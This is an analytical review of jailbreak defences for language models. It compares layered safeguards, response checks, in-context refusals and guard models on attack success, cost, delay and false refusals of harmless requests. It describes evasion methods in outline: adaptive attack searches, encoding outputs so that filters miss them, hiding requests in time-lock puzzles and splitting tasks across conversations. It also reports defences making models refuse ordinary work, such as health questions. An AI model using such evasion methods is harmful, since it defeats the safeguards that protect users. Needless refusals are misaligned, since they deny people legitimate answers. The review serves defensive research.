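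The layered defence did much worse on Qwen than on Llama, and much of the difference probably comes from how readily each model answers harmful requests. The self-reminder, which involves no check, also failed far more often on Qwen (60.3% compared with 16.3%). Bayoumi and colleagues link the layered defence's result to how well each model checks responses. However, on the fixed prompts, Qwen's check caught a larger share of harmful responses than Llama's did, though the Llama figure is based on only 18 responses.

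The check's separate contribution is reported only for the fixed prompts. On Qwen, when attackers had ten attempts, the layered defence did 11.7 points better than spotlighting, but how much of that improvement came from the check is unknown.

### Layers that fail together

If two layers each let through 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 4% get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a formula that does not assume independence:

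$$P(\text{both fail}) = ab + r\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the shares of attacks that each layer lets through, and $r$ is the correlation between their failures on the same prompts. If $r$ is 0.5, the 4% becomes 12%.

Researchers tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, one at a time, against an attack search that adapted to each. A trained guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%. With each of the other six, including a system prompt encouraging refusal, attack success stayed between 65% and 75%.

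The researchers then removed the guard model and attacked the other six defences as a single system. Multiplying the six separate attack success rates would predict a rate of about 14%, but this counts the model's own refusals six times. A more careful estimate, which counts only the behaviours on which all six defences had failed separately, is 47%. The measured rate was 57%. The researchers also tested four pairs of defences, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

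The 47% may be too low partly because a behaviour drops out of the count if a search happens to fail against just one of the six safeguards, even if another search would have succeeded.

Chance could also explain much of the overlap that Bayoumi and colleagues found between two defences' failures. Of the behaviours that the attacker got from Qwen under spotlighting, it also got 73% under the self-reminder. The researchers take this as a sign that the two defences share a weakness. But the attacker beat the self-reminder on 60.3% of all behaviours, so we would expect an overlap of about 60% even if the failures were unrelated.

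Repeating two of the attacks with a new random seed changed the outcome for about a quarter of the behaviours but left the totals the same. That implies an overlap of roughly 74% to 83% between two runs against the same defence. The overlap between spotlighting and the self-reminder was almost as high.

The cause may lie more in the requests than in the defences, since some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others whatever the defence. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for this, 71% of the correlation between their weaker safeguards disappeared.

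Even a strong defence layer's failure rate depends on the attack method. One guard model let through 3% under the main search but 19% when another language model rewrote the prompts, although the second attack used only a thirtieth of the search budget.

### Screening prompts first

Most users ask for nothing harmful, so an operator might want to defend only against suspicious prompts. Bayoumi and colleagues first built their defence this way. They scored each prompt with a classifier, then paraphrased and spotlighted only those it flagged.

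The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful prompts safe, so the model received them with no defence. Those prompts accounted for 73% of successful attacks. On Qwen, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time with the classifier, compared with 20.3% when spotlighting was used on every prompt. The researchers removed the classifier and accepted that harmless requests would go through the defence too.

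Screening can still save money if the first stage rarely misses an attack, so Anthropic made the first stage of its cascade oversensitive.

### Hiding the replies from the attacker

Unlike a fixed prompt, an attacker with ten attempts can try different wordings and learn from the model's responses. To separate these two advantages, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen for 100 behaviours but told the attacker only that each attempt had failed.

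| Defence | Fixed prompts | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered | 11 | 41 | 48 |

The attacker gained most of its advantage from trying again. Reading the replies added only two successes against the undefended model and seven against the layered defence. Making refusals less informative would therefore have done little to stop this attacker.

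A stronger attacker might make better use of the replies. Mistral-7B is a small model and received only the first 500 characters of each reply. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 100 behaviours the experiment could easily miss a moderate benefit.

The successful prompts worked mainly on the system they were written for. When the researchers tried the prompts that had beaten a defended Qwen, each once on Llama with the same defence, only 7% succeeded. This is a reason to be wary of testing a new defence on old attacks, even ones that were adaptive when they were written.

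### How small chances add up

If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of working at least once.

They also found that repeating a plain request can work without the very high randomness setting that Chouldechova and colleagues used. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B at an ordinary randomness setting. With one response per request, their judging model found no harmful answers. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, or about 42% according to an informal review by hand. Testing a request only once can therefore miss harmful answers that the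 model gives when the request is repeated.

The formula does not work if $p$ is the average success rate on a fixed benchmark. The table compares the formula's predictions for ten attempts with what Bayoumi and colleagues measured.

| Model | Defence | Fixed prompts | Predicted for ten attempts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 34.0% | 98% | 74.3% |
| Qwen | Layered | 9.7% | 64% | 45.0% |
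| Llama | None | 21.7% | 91% | 47.7% |
| Llama | Layered | 4.0% | 34% | 11.7% |

All the predictions are too high, probably in part because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose a defence never fails on half of the requests and fails 20% of the time on the other half. Its average failure rate is 10%, so the formula gives 65% after ten attempts. But the attacker can succeed only on the second half, and after ten attempts will have succeeded on about 45% of all requests.

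In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attacked leading models with 159 HarmBench prompts and found that the chance of success differed between prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by a constant factor with each new attempt. The average success rate across all prompts approached 100% much more slowly, because a few prompts had an extremely low chance of success on each attempt.

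For example, if the chance of success per attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the share of requests on which the attacker has not yet succeeded after $K$ attempts is $1/(K+1)$. To halve that share, the attacker has to roughly double the number of attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the slow improvement with a power law, a curve in which the remaining gap is proportional to a fixed power of $K$, the number of attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt eventually worked on it. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the general result, finding no clean power law. Extending a curve from ten attempts to a thousand is therefore risky.

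The assumption that attempts are independent also fails when the attacker revises the prompt. Later attempts may be better because the attacker has learned from earlier ones, or worse because the attacker is stuck on one bad idea.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless response for a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will report a false success within ten attempts on 9.6% of behaviours. Bayoumi and colleagues stopped each attack at the first response their classifier flagged, and they do not report checking those responses by hand. The 11.7% for the layered defence on Llama could therefore include many false successes, but errors at that rate could not account for all of the 45.0% on Qwen.

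### What no filter can guarantee

Better filters would lower these rates, but *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) sets out several theoretical limits on filtering text by its meaning.

Rice's theorem, a standard result in computing, implies that no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as acting like a virus. A filter that classifies code by what it would do must therefore make mistakes. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length, so Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers.

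*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) extends this to any rule about text. If a model can produce every finite text, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and allows all others exists only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the rule forbids, because the filter would itself be that algorithm. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could correct a finite number with a list of exceptions and so produce a perfect filter.

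Infinitely many mistakes can still be a tiny share of all outputs, and the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter is possible in principle, though it might be far too large to build. Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule about meaning should state how many errors it tolerates and against what kind of attacker.

The second argument from Glukhov and colleagues does apply to outputs of limited length. It assumes that:

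- the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes;
- the user can decode the result;
- a harmful text is still harmful in code, if the recipient can decode it;
- the filter sees only the output and does not know the code.

For any harmless text and any harmful one, some code turns the harmful text into the harmless one, so a user who knows that code could recover the harmful text. Under the third assumption, a filter that blocks the harmful text must then block the harmless one too. The filter therefore has to block everything or nothing.

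The argument depends heavily on the filter not seeing the prompt. A user normally has to explain the code to the model, and a classifier that reads both the prompt and the response may notice the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such checks. Real models also make mistakes with complicated codes. Anthropic found that disguised answers scored much lower on science questions.

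A check on the whole conversation does not stop an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless parts and asks for each in a separate conversation. The attacker must know how to divide the task and combine the answers, so this method is less useful to a novice. Because each response can be harmless on its own, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that tests should measure how much the responses help someone infer dangerous knowledge, as well as whether each response is dangerous. It also warns that a proper defence would make the model less useful to ordinary users.

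### When a filter has less computing power than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether a filter can work within a reasonable amount of computation. Their main result uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message quickly but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker uses one to hide a harmful request in a prompt. The model has enough computing power to uncover the request, but a much faster filter does not, and it cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

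The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter runs much faster than the model. It concerns a model that Ball and colleagues constructed to look for such puzzles and follow what it finds, and they say that this model may behave in a contrived way. The result proves that some models have no effective fast prompt filter, but it does not prove this for every model.

Two further results apply to filters with more computing power, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key, which ordinary chatbots do not do.

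Ball and colleagues' result for response checks is broader in one respect, because it applies even if the check uses more computation than the model. But it assumes a kind of harm that no efficient check can recognise from the text. They point out that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to identify. Harm is easier to identify in many phishing emails than in one of their examples, an elaborate business plan that would quietly exclude certain customers.

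Theorems about filters rule out a general guarantee of safety for those that see only the text going in and out. The work that proves them concludes that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but the theorems don't establish how often a particular filter fails on a particular model, which only tests can show. They also give little reason to doubt a check that reads the model's activations, since they assume the filter has no access to the model's internals.

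### Raising the attacker's cost

Bayoumi and colleagues say their defence aims to make attacks require more resources, not to prevent them altogether. In their experiments, attacking one behaviour still took only about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. By contrast, red-teamers testing Anthropic's latest research classifier made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability.

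An operator can also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 3% of the time, while at least one of 90 will succeed about 60% of the time. A service could count refused and blocked requests and suspend an account after a certain number. But attackers could open new accounts, and a low limit would shut out users whose harmless questions the system had refused.

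Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers often manage risks that they cannot remove. They suggest measures such as monitoring users and controlling what untrusted people and documents can make a system do. For very sensitive uses, an operator could restrict the model to outputs approved in advance, though this would make it much less useful.

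*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It multiplies the cost of a response by the number of responses needed to test each candidate prompt and by the number of candidates the attacker would expect to test, with an adjustment for near-duplicates. If a response costs one cent, each candidate needs 20 responses and one candidate in 500 works, the attacker should expect to spend $100.

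When no candidate works, the method gives a minimum cost with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the attacker tests a set of candidates in random order, so the cost could be much lower for someone who thinks of a new kind of attack.

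## Running costs and wrongly refused requests

A defence runs on every request, and nearly all requests to an ordinary service are harmless. The operator pays for the extra computation each time, and users wait longer and have some harmless requests refused.

### What each defence adds to a request

Suppose a request has $n$ tokens, including the system prompt, and the response has $m$. If the operator pays $p$ for each token the model reads and $w$ for each token it writes, an undefended exchange costs

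$$C = pn + wm.$$

Adding $k$ demonstrations of $d$ tokens each gives

$$C_{\text{demo}} = p(n + kd) + wm.$$

A response check leaves the first call alone and adds another. The judge reads the response and $q$ tokens of instructions, then writes a verdict of $v$ tokens:

$$C_{\text{check}} = pn + wm + p(m + q) + wv.$$

An exchange classifier also reads the request, which adds another $pn$. A smaller judge has lower prices than the main model.

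Caching can further reduce the computation that demonstrations require. Later text cannot affect earlier tokens, so a server can store the results for a fixed opening and reuse them in every request. This works for a fixed set of refusals at the start of the prompt, but not for SafeEnd, which puts its refusal after a query that changes every time, or for retrieved examples, which change with the query.

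The following example uses round numbers, all of them assumptions:

- The request has 200 tokens and the response has 400.
- Each demonstration has 50 tokens.
- The judge is the same model. It reads 50 tokens of instructions and writes a five-token verdict.
- A written token costs five units, a read token costs one and a cached token costs a tenth of a unit.
- The model reads 5,000 tokens per second and writes 50.

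The undefended exchange costs 200 + 5 × 400 = 2,200 units.

| Defence | Added units | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Two demonstrations, cached | 10 | 0.5% |
| Two demonstrations, not cached | 100 | 5% |
| Ten demonstrations, not cached | 500 | 23% |
| Self-examination, five-token verdict | 475 | 22% |
| Self-examination, 100-token explanation | 950 | 43% |
| Repeating the first 60 tokens, as in PARDEN | 750 | 34% |
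| Repeating the whole response | 2,450 | 111% |
| Guard model at a tenth of the price | 48 | 2% |

The cost of checking a response depends more on what the judge writes than on what it reads. A judge that explains its answer can cost twice as much as one that answers only yes or no. Longer responses also cost more to check because the judge has to read all of them, while the cost of demonstrations doesn't depend on response length. At these prices, self-examination is cheaper than two uncached demonstrations only when the response is shorter than 25 tokens.

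A demonstration that makes the model refuse also saves the operator the cost of generating a long answer, whereas a response check rejects a harmful answer only after the model has generated all of it.

### Waiting for the first word

In the same example, two demonstrations add 0.02 seconds of reading. Self-examination adds 0.19 seconds, so the full exchange takes 8.23 seconds instead of 8.04. But with the check, the user sees nothing for more than eight seconds, whereas an undefended chatbot can show its first word in less than a tenth of a second and let the user read along.

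Common measures of delay don't capture this. In their survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues define extra delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the time without it, which would be 0.19 seconds here. They expect output checks to be slower than input filters because output checks have to wait for the model to finish. A classifier that reads the response during generation avoids most of the wait.

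The survey also measures how much a defense increases peak memory use on the graphics processor. Self-examination needs no second set of weights, because the same model writes the response and checks it. A separate guard model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights alone.

The same group had earlier tried to remove the wait by checking the request instead of the response. In *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a second model checks the user's request while the first answers it. The system holds back the answer until the second model outputs "No", meaning it found nothing harmful. More than 95% of 805 ordinary requests had no extra delay in three of the four setups built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 80% had none in the fourth. With a fine-tuned Llama 2 as the second model, the average delay on ordinary requests was at most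 0.01 seconds.

These figures again cover the complete reply, so the user may still have to wait for the verdict before seeing the first word. The method also loses the main advantage of a response check, that the judge can see what the model wrote.

### Comparisons on older models

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested the in-context defence and self-examination side by side. They also presented their own defence, which alters the probabilities of the first few tokens. They used one demonstration for the in-context defence and the question from Phute and colleagues for self-examination. The table shows attack success on Vicuna 7B, scored by checking responses for refusal phrases.

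| Attack | No defence | One refusal in the prompt | Self-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 70% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 80% | 4% |
| PAIR | 88% | 54% | 12% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Templates collected online | 40% | 38% | 12% |

Self-examination worked much better than the in-context demonstration on Vicuna, except against DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction. On Llama 2 7B, the demonstration did better. It cut the success rate of all six attacks in the study to zero, while 12% of GCG attacks got past self-examination.

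Both defences, however, sharply lowered Llama 2's MT-Bench score, from 6.38 out of 10 to 3.96 with the demonstration and 1.31 with self-examination. Xu and colleagues suggest that self-examination often mistook harmless answers for harmful ones. If blocked answers score 1 and the rest still average 6.38, a score of 1.31 means the check blocked about 94% of answers.

Phute and colleagues found a false positive rate of only 9% when Llama 2 judged its own responses. The order of the prompt may explain part of the difference from Xu and colleagues' result. Xu and colleagues put the question before the response, and in Phute and colleagues' tests this order raised Llama 2's false positive rate to 42%. A large gap remains, so the wording of the question or the kind of response must also matter.

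The demonstration was also a poor choice. It showed a refusal of a request about child abuse and came from the *DeepInception* paper, where a demonstration had led Llama 2 to decline a harmless request. The fall in Llama 2's MT-Bench score suggests that this problem was common with that model. Vicuna's score rose slightly with the same demonstration, from 6.70 to 6.81.

The demonstration increased the time per token by 1% on both models, in line with the overhead of 2% or less reported for the in-context defence. Self-examination increased it by 18% on Vicuna and 45% on Llama 2. Most of the test prompts were attacks, which Llama 2 usually refused in a few words, so the verdict probably took a long time relative to the response.

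The *SELFDEFEND* tests cover a wider range of attacks and include some evidence about ordinary requests. The in-context defence again used one demonstration. The parallel check in this table is the fine-tuned Llama 2, which summarises the purpose of a request before judging it. Attack success is a simple average over ten attacks.

| Protected model | Attack success: none | One refusal | Parallel check | Ordinary requests answered: none | One refusal | Parallel check |
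|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 46% | 13% | 97.7% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 18% | 9% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 47% | 12% | 98.8% | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 70% | 11% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 96.4% |

The demonstration gave GPT-4 some protection and barely reduced the share of ordinary requests it answered. It gave Mistral no protection on average, and Mistral answered nearly four percentage points fewer ordinary requests. Llama 2 again refused far more often, this time on questions that people might really ask a chatbot. These results come from the designers of the parallel check, who had reason to tune their own method more carefully than the others.

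### Two studies from 2026 that disagree

More recent studies test newer models, but their results on self-examination conflict. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six open models and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. (This Zhang did not work on PARDEN.) The table shows full refusals of harmless requests on XSTest and on Open Assistant, a collection of real questions to chatbots.

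| Model | XSTest: none | In-context defence | Self-examination | Open Assistant: none | In-context defence | Self-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.4% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.4% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.8% | 3.6% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 8.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

The partial refusal rates are harder to use because the paper's counting seems inconsistent. For one defence on Phi, the full and partial rates add up to 111%, so the partial rate must sometimes include the full refusals.

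On Llama-3.1-8B, self-examination raised full refusals on XSTest from 4.8% to 19.2%. Mia and colleagues found a false refusal rate of only 5.2% with a similar check, Self-Eval, on the same model and benchmark, compared with 7.2% with the in-context defence and 8.0% with no defence.

A check that only blocks responses cannot make a model refuse less often, so the fall from 8.0% to 5.2%, about seven requests out of 250, must be due to chance or something else in the setup. If chance can produce a difference that large, the smaller gap between 5.2% with Self-Eval and 7.2% with demonstrations is no evidence that Self-Eval causes fewer false refusals.

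Chance cannot explain the gap between 5.2% and 19.2%. Mia and colleagues found the lower rate even though they counted partial refusals as well as full ones, which should have raised it. They also used a different judge, GPT-5-mini, and ran the model inside an agent with tools and memory, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested a plain chatbot.

The most likely cause is how the check was implemented. The self-reminder is a fixed piece of text, and two separate studies of it got similar results. Mia and colleagues found that it raised Llama's false refusals from 8.0% to 22.0%, and Bayoumi and colleagues found a rise from 8.0% to 22.8%. The model and the benchmark can therefore give stable results across laboratories. Self-examination leaves more choices to whoever builds it, including how to word the question, where to put it and what counts as a "yes".

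The choice of model also matters. On Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model that reasons before it answers, Mia and colleagues found false refusal rates of 2.4% with no defence, 4.4% with Self-Eval and 7.6% with the in-context defence. On the older Qwen2-7B, self-examination caused far more refusals than the in-context defence. A model that reasons may be a better judge, but comparing two different studies cannot establish this.

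The disagreement matters less for ordinary requests. On Open Assistant, self-examination raised the rate of full refusals by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points in each of the six models. That is still a substantial drawback, but the increase is much smaller than the XSTest results for Llama and Qwen suggest.

### What the extra refusals buy

A rise in false refusals might be worthwhile if the defence also stopped many harmful responses. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of unsafe XSTest requests that each model answered. On Llama, self-examination left this share unchanged at 7.5%, while the in-context defence cut it to 6.5%. On Mistral, the in-context defence raised it from 28% to 35%.

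These requests contained no jailbreaks, and the judge recorded whether the model complied, not whether the answer was dangerous. A mild answer to an unsafe request would therefore count as a failure even if the check was right to release it. Still, Llama's results on this benchmark showed many more refusals and no measurable gain in protection.

In the nine jailbreak attacks that Mia and colleagues ran on Llama, the average success rate fell from 34.0% to 20.2% with the in-context defence and to 17.8% with Self-Eval. This gap of 2.4 percentage points is much smaller than the lead that self-examination had on Vicuna. The in-context defence did better against DeepInception (16% compared with 26%) and TAP (24% compared with 38%). Self-Eval did better against AutoDAN (44% compared with 66%) and against an attack that wraps the request in program code (22% compared with 46%).

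### Tokens and time

Mia and colleagues report an average of 506 tokens per request for the in-context defence on Llama and 297 for Self-Eval, compared with 298 for no defence. The Self-Eval total probably leaves out the call that checks the response, since the judge has to use tokens to read it.

Self-Eval raised the time to produce the final response from 4.28 to 5.15 seconds, or 20%, while the in-context defence reduced it to 3.84 seconds. For Qwen, the reported token counts for Self-Eval and the self-reminder are identical to two decimal places. Two different methods are very unlikely to produce identical counts, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

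Zhang and colleagues did count the second call. Their results on Open Assistant questions fit the cost model well:

| Model | Defence | Tokens read | Tokens written | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67 | 504 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | In-context defence | 120 | 408 | −19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-examination | 624 | 560 | +12% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 41 | 436 | |
| Mistral-7B | In-context defence | 88 | 306 | −30% |
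| Mistral-7B | Self-examination | 507 | 487 | +12% |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 51 | 355 | |
| Qwen2-7B | In-context defence | 103 | 331 | −6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Self-examination | 449 | 362 | +3% |

On Llama, self-examination added 557 input tokens, the length of a typical response plus about 50 tokens of instructions. It also added about 55 output tokens, so the verdicts were probably longer than a plain yes or no.

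The in-context defence saved time because the models wrote less. Extra refusals cannot account for most of the reduction, since full refusals on Mistral rose by only 1.5 percentage points while the average response became 30% shorter. The model seems to have copied the brevity of the demonstrated refusals when it answered ordinary questions. At the prices in the worked example, the demonstrations would cut the cost of running Llama by about 16%, and self-examination would raise it by 32%. Users who wanted a detailed answer might not see the shorter responses as a saving.

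Zhang and colleagues warn that the absolute figures depend on how the operator runs the model, including batch size and caching, and that readers should use them only for comparison.

Running time can grow much more in an agent. In the tests by Mia and colleagues, an attack on the agent's planning took an average of 122 seconds with no defence, 133 with the in-context defence and 503 with Self-Eval. For an attack on the agent's memory, the times were 33, 34 and 104 seconds. One short verdict on a final response would not take that long, so the agent probably ran the check, or repeated its own work, several times.

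### Refusals that accuracy tests reveal

Zhang and colleagues also tested three of the models on school mathematics, instruction following and specialist multiple-choice questions. Self-examination lowered Llama's accuracy on instruction following by 3.5 percentage points, and no other result fell by as much as two points. The in-context defence lowered accuracy only slightly in most tests, but Llama's accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 36%.

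Llama Guard, the guard model tested, lowered accuracy much more on some subjects. Llama's accuracy fell from 53% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 9% on law, while its mathematics scores hardly changed. The other two models showed the same pattern.

A response check can lower a model's accuracy on medical questions only by withholding answers, so unless something else went wrong in the test, Llama Guard must have blocked at least seven in ten of Llama's correct answers about health. Yet on XSTest, a benchmark built around alarming words, it barely changed the rate of full refusals, which went from 8.0% to 8.4% on Qwen and from 6.4% to 5.2% on Gemma. Such a benchmark can fail to reveal that a guard model blocks answers across an entire subject, so a company with a medical chatbot would have to test the guard on medical questions.

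A defense can preserve a model's accuracy and still make it refuse many ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues recommend filters for improbable wording as the safest default for general assistants, and the one they tested barely changed accuracy scores. However, it fully refused more than 40% of ordinary Open Assistant questions on every model.

### The cost of combining layers

The layered defence from Bayoumi and colleagues combines spotlighting, a self-reminder and self-examination. It refused more harmless requests than spotlighting or the self-reminder did alone. The table shows refusals on XSTest.

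| Defence | Safe requests: Qwen | Safe requests: Llama | Unsafe requests: Qwen | Unsafe requests: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.0% | 88.5% | 96.5% |
| Self-reminder | 10.8% | 22.8% | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| Spotlighting | 12.4% | 13.6% | 89.5% | 95.0% |
| Layered | 19.6% | 25.6% | 90.0% | 98.0% |

Most of the false refusals came from the model itself, which refused after reading the hardened prompt. The response check caused 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. The check wrongly blocked 6.4% of the safe requests on Qwen and 1.6% on Llama, while the model itself refused 13.2% and 24.0%.

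Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that a cheaper configuration probably exists. The obvious candidate is a response check with no hardening, which they did not test. It might cause more false refusals than these counts indicate, because it would also have to judge answers to the requests that the hardened model refused.

They also calculate how far attack success fell for each percentage point of extra false refusals, using the attacker with ten attempts. On Qwen, it fell by 11.7 points for the self-reminder, 6.3 for spotlighting and 2.9 for the layered defence. They take this as a sign that further gains in robustness bring more false refusals as defences are added. The self-reminder figure is based on three extra refusals out of 250, so it could easily have been half or twice as large. The same calculation for Llama gives 2.1, 2.9 and 2.0, with no clear advantage for single defences.

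The check added one call per request, in which the model read the response and wrote a single word. The added instructions took almost no computation. As with demonstrations, the part of the defence that used less computation caused most of the wrong refusals.

### When almost every request is harmless

Even a small error rate produces many wrong refusals when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the model answers all of them. A check that flags 98% of harmful responses and 9% of harmless ones would flag 98 harmful responses and 8,991 harmless ones. Phute and colleagues found these rates when Llama 2 judged its own responses with the question placed last.

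The check catches 98 harmful responses. It also blocks 9% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 8,991. Only about one blocked response in 93 is harmful. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of responses that are harmful, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of blocked responses that are really harmful is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

On Llama 2, PARDEN catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly blocks 2.0% of harmless ones. If 100 of every 100,000 responses were harmful, it would block 90 harmful responses and 1,998 harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but it still means about 22 harmless responses blocked for every harmful one. For half of the blocked responses to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

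The 9% is uncertain because it seems to come from four errors in 43 responses. The true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 22%, which would mean 3,000 to 22,000 wrongly blocked answers.

Better alignment makes this ratio worse. If the model already refuses 90 of the 100 harmful requests, the check has only ten harmful responses left to catch, but it still blocks about as many harmless ones. An operator can reduce the number of wrongly blocked responses with a cascade, in which a second judge reviews only the responses that the first check flags. If the second judge cleared 95% of the false alarms, about 450 would remain, and it would have to read only one response in eleven.

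In the *SELFDEFEND* tests, adding one demonstration lowered the share of ordinary requests that GPT-3.5 answered by 1.7 percentage points, or about 1,700 requests in 100,000. These refusals are harder to find than those caused by a response check, because the model never writes the answer it would otherwise have given. With a response check, the operator can save the blocked answers and have someone review a sample.

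XSTest rates do not belong in this calculation, because, as Bayoumi and colleagues point out, they are far higher than ordinary traffic would produce.

### The defences side by side

The last column gives changes in percentage points unless otherwise noted. The rates come from different models and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | Access needed | Added computation | Delay | False refusals |
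|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals before the query | Control of the prompt | A few short examples to read, mostly avoidable with caching | About 1% more time per token (Xu and colleagues) | Up 0.3 to 9.0 on ordinary requests (Wang and colleagues) |
| One refusal after the query | Control of the prompt | One short example, not cached | About 0.05 seconds on a long prompt (Chen and colleagues) | Up 0.2 to 0.4 on XSTest (Chen and colleagues) |
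| Parallel check of the request | Control over when the answer appears | A second model reads every request | None for most ordinary requests | Up 0.2 to 0.8 on ordinary requests (Wang and colleagues) |
| Self-examination | Control over when the answer appears | A second reading of the response, plus a verdict | The user waits for the whole response and the verdict | Up 1.5 to 3.5 on ordinary requests (Zhang and colleagues) |
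| Separate guard model | Control over when the answer appears, and memory for a second model | A second reading, usually by a smaller model | The same wait, unless it reads during generation | Little change on XSTest, but large losses on health and law (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Hardened prompt with self-examination | Control of the prompt and of when the answer appears | Fixed instructions, a second reading and a one-word verdict | The user waits for the whole response and the verdict | Up 10.0 and 17.6 on XSTest (Bayoumi and colleagues) |
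| Probe followed by an exchange classifier | The model's internal activations | Very little for most exchanges, and a full check for about 5.5% | Little, because it runs during generation | 0.05% of production queries refused, rightly or wrongly (Cunningham and colleagues) |
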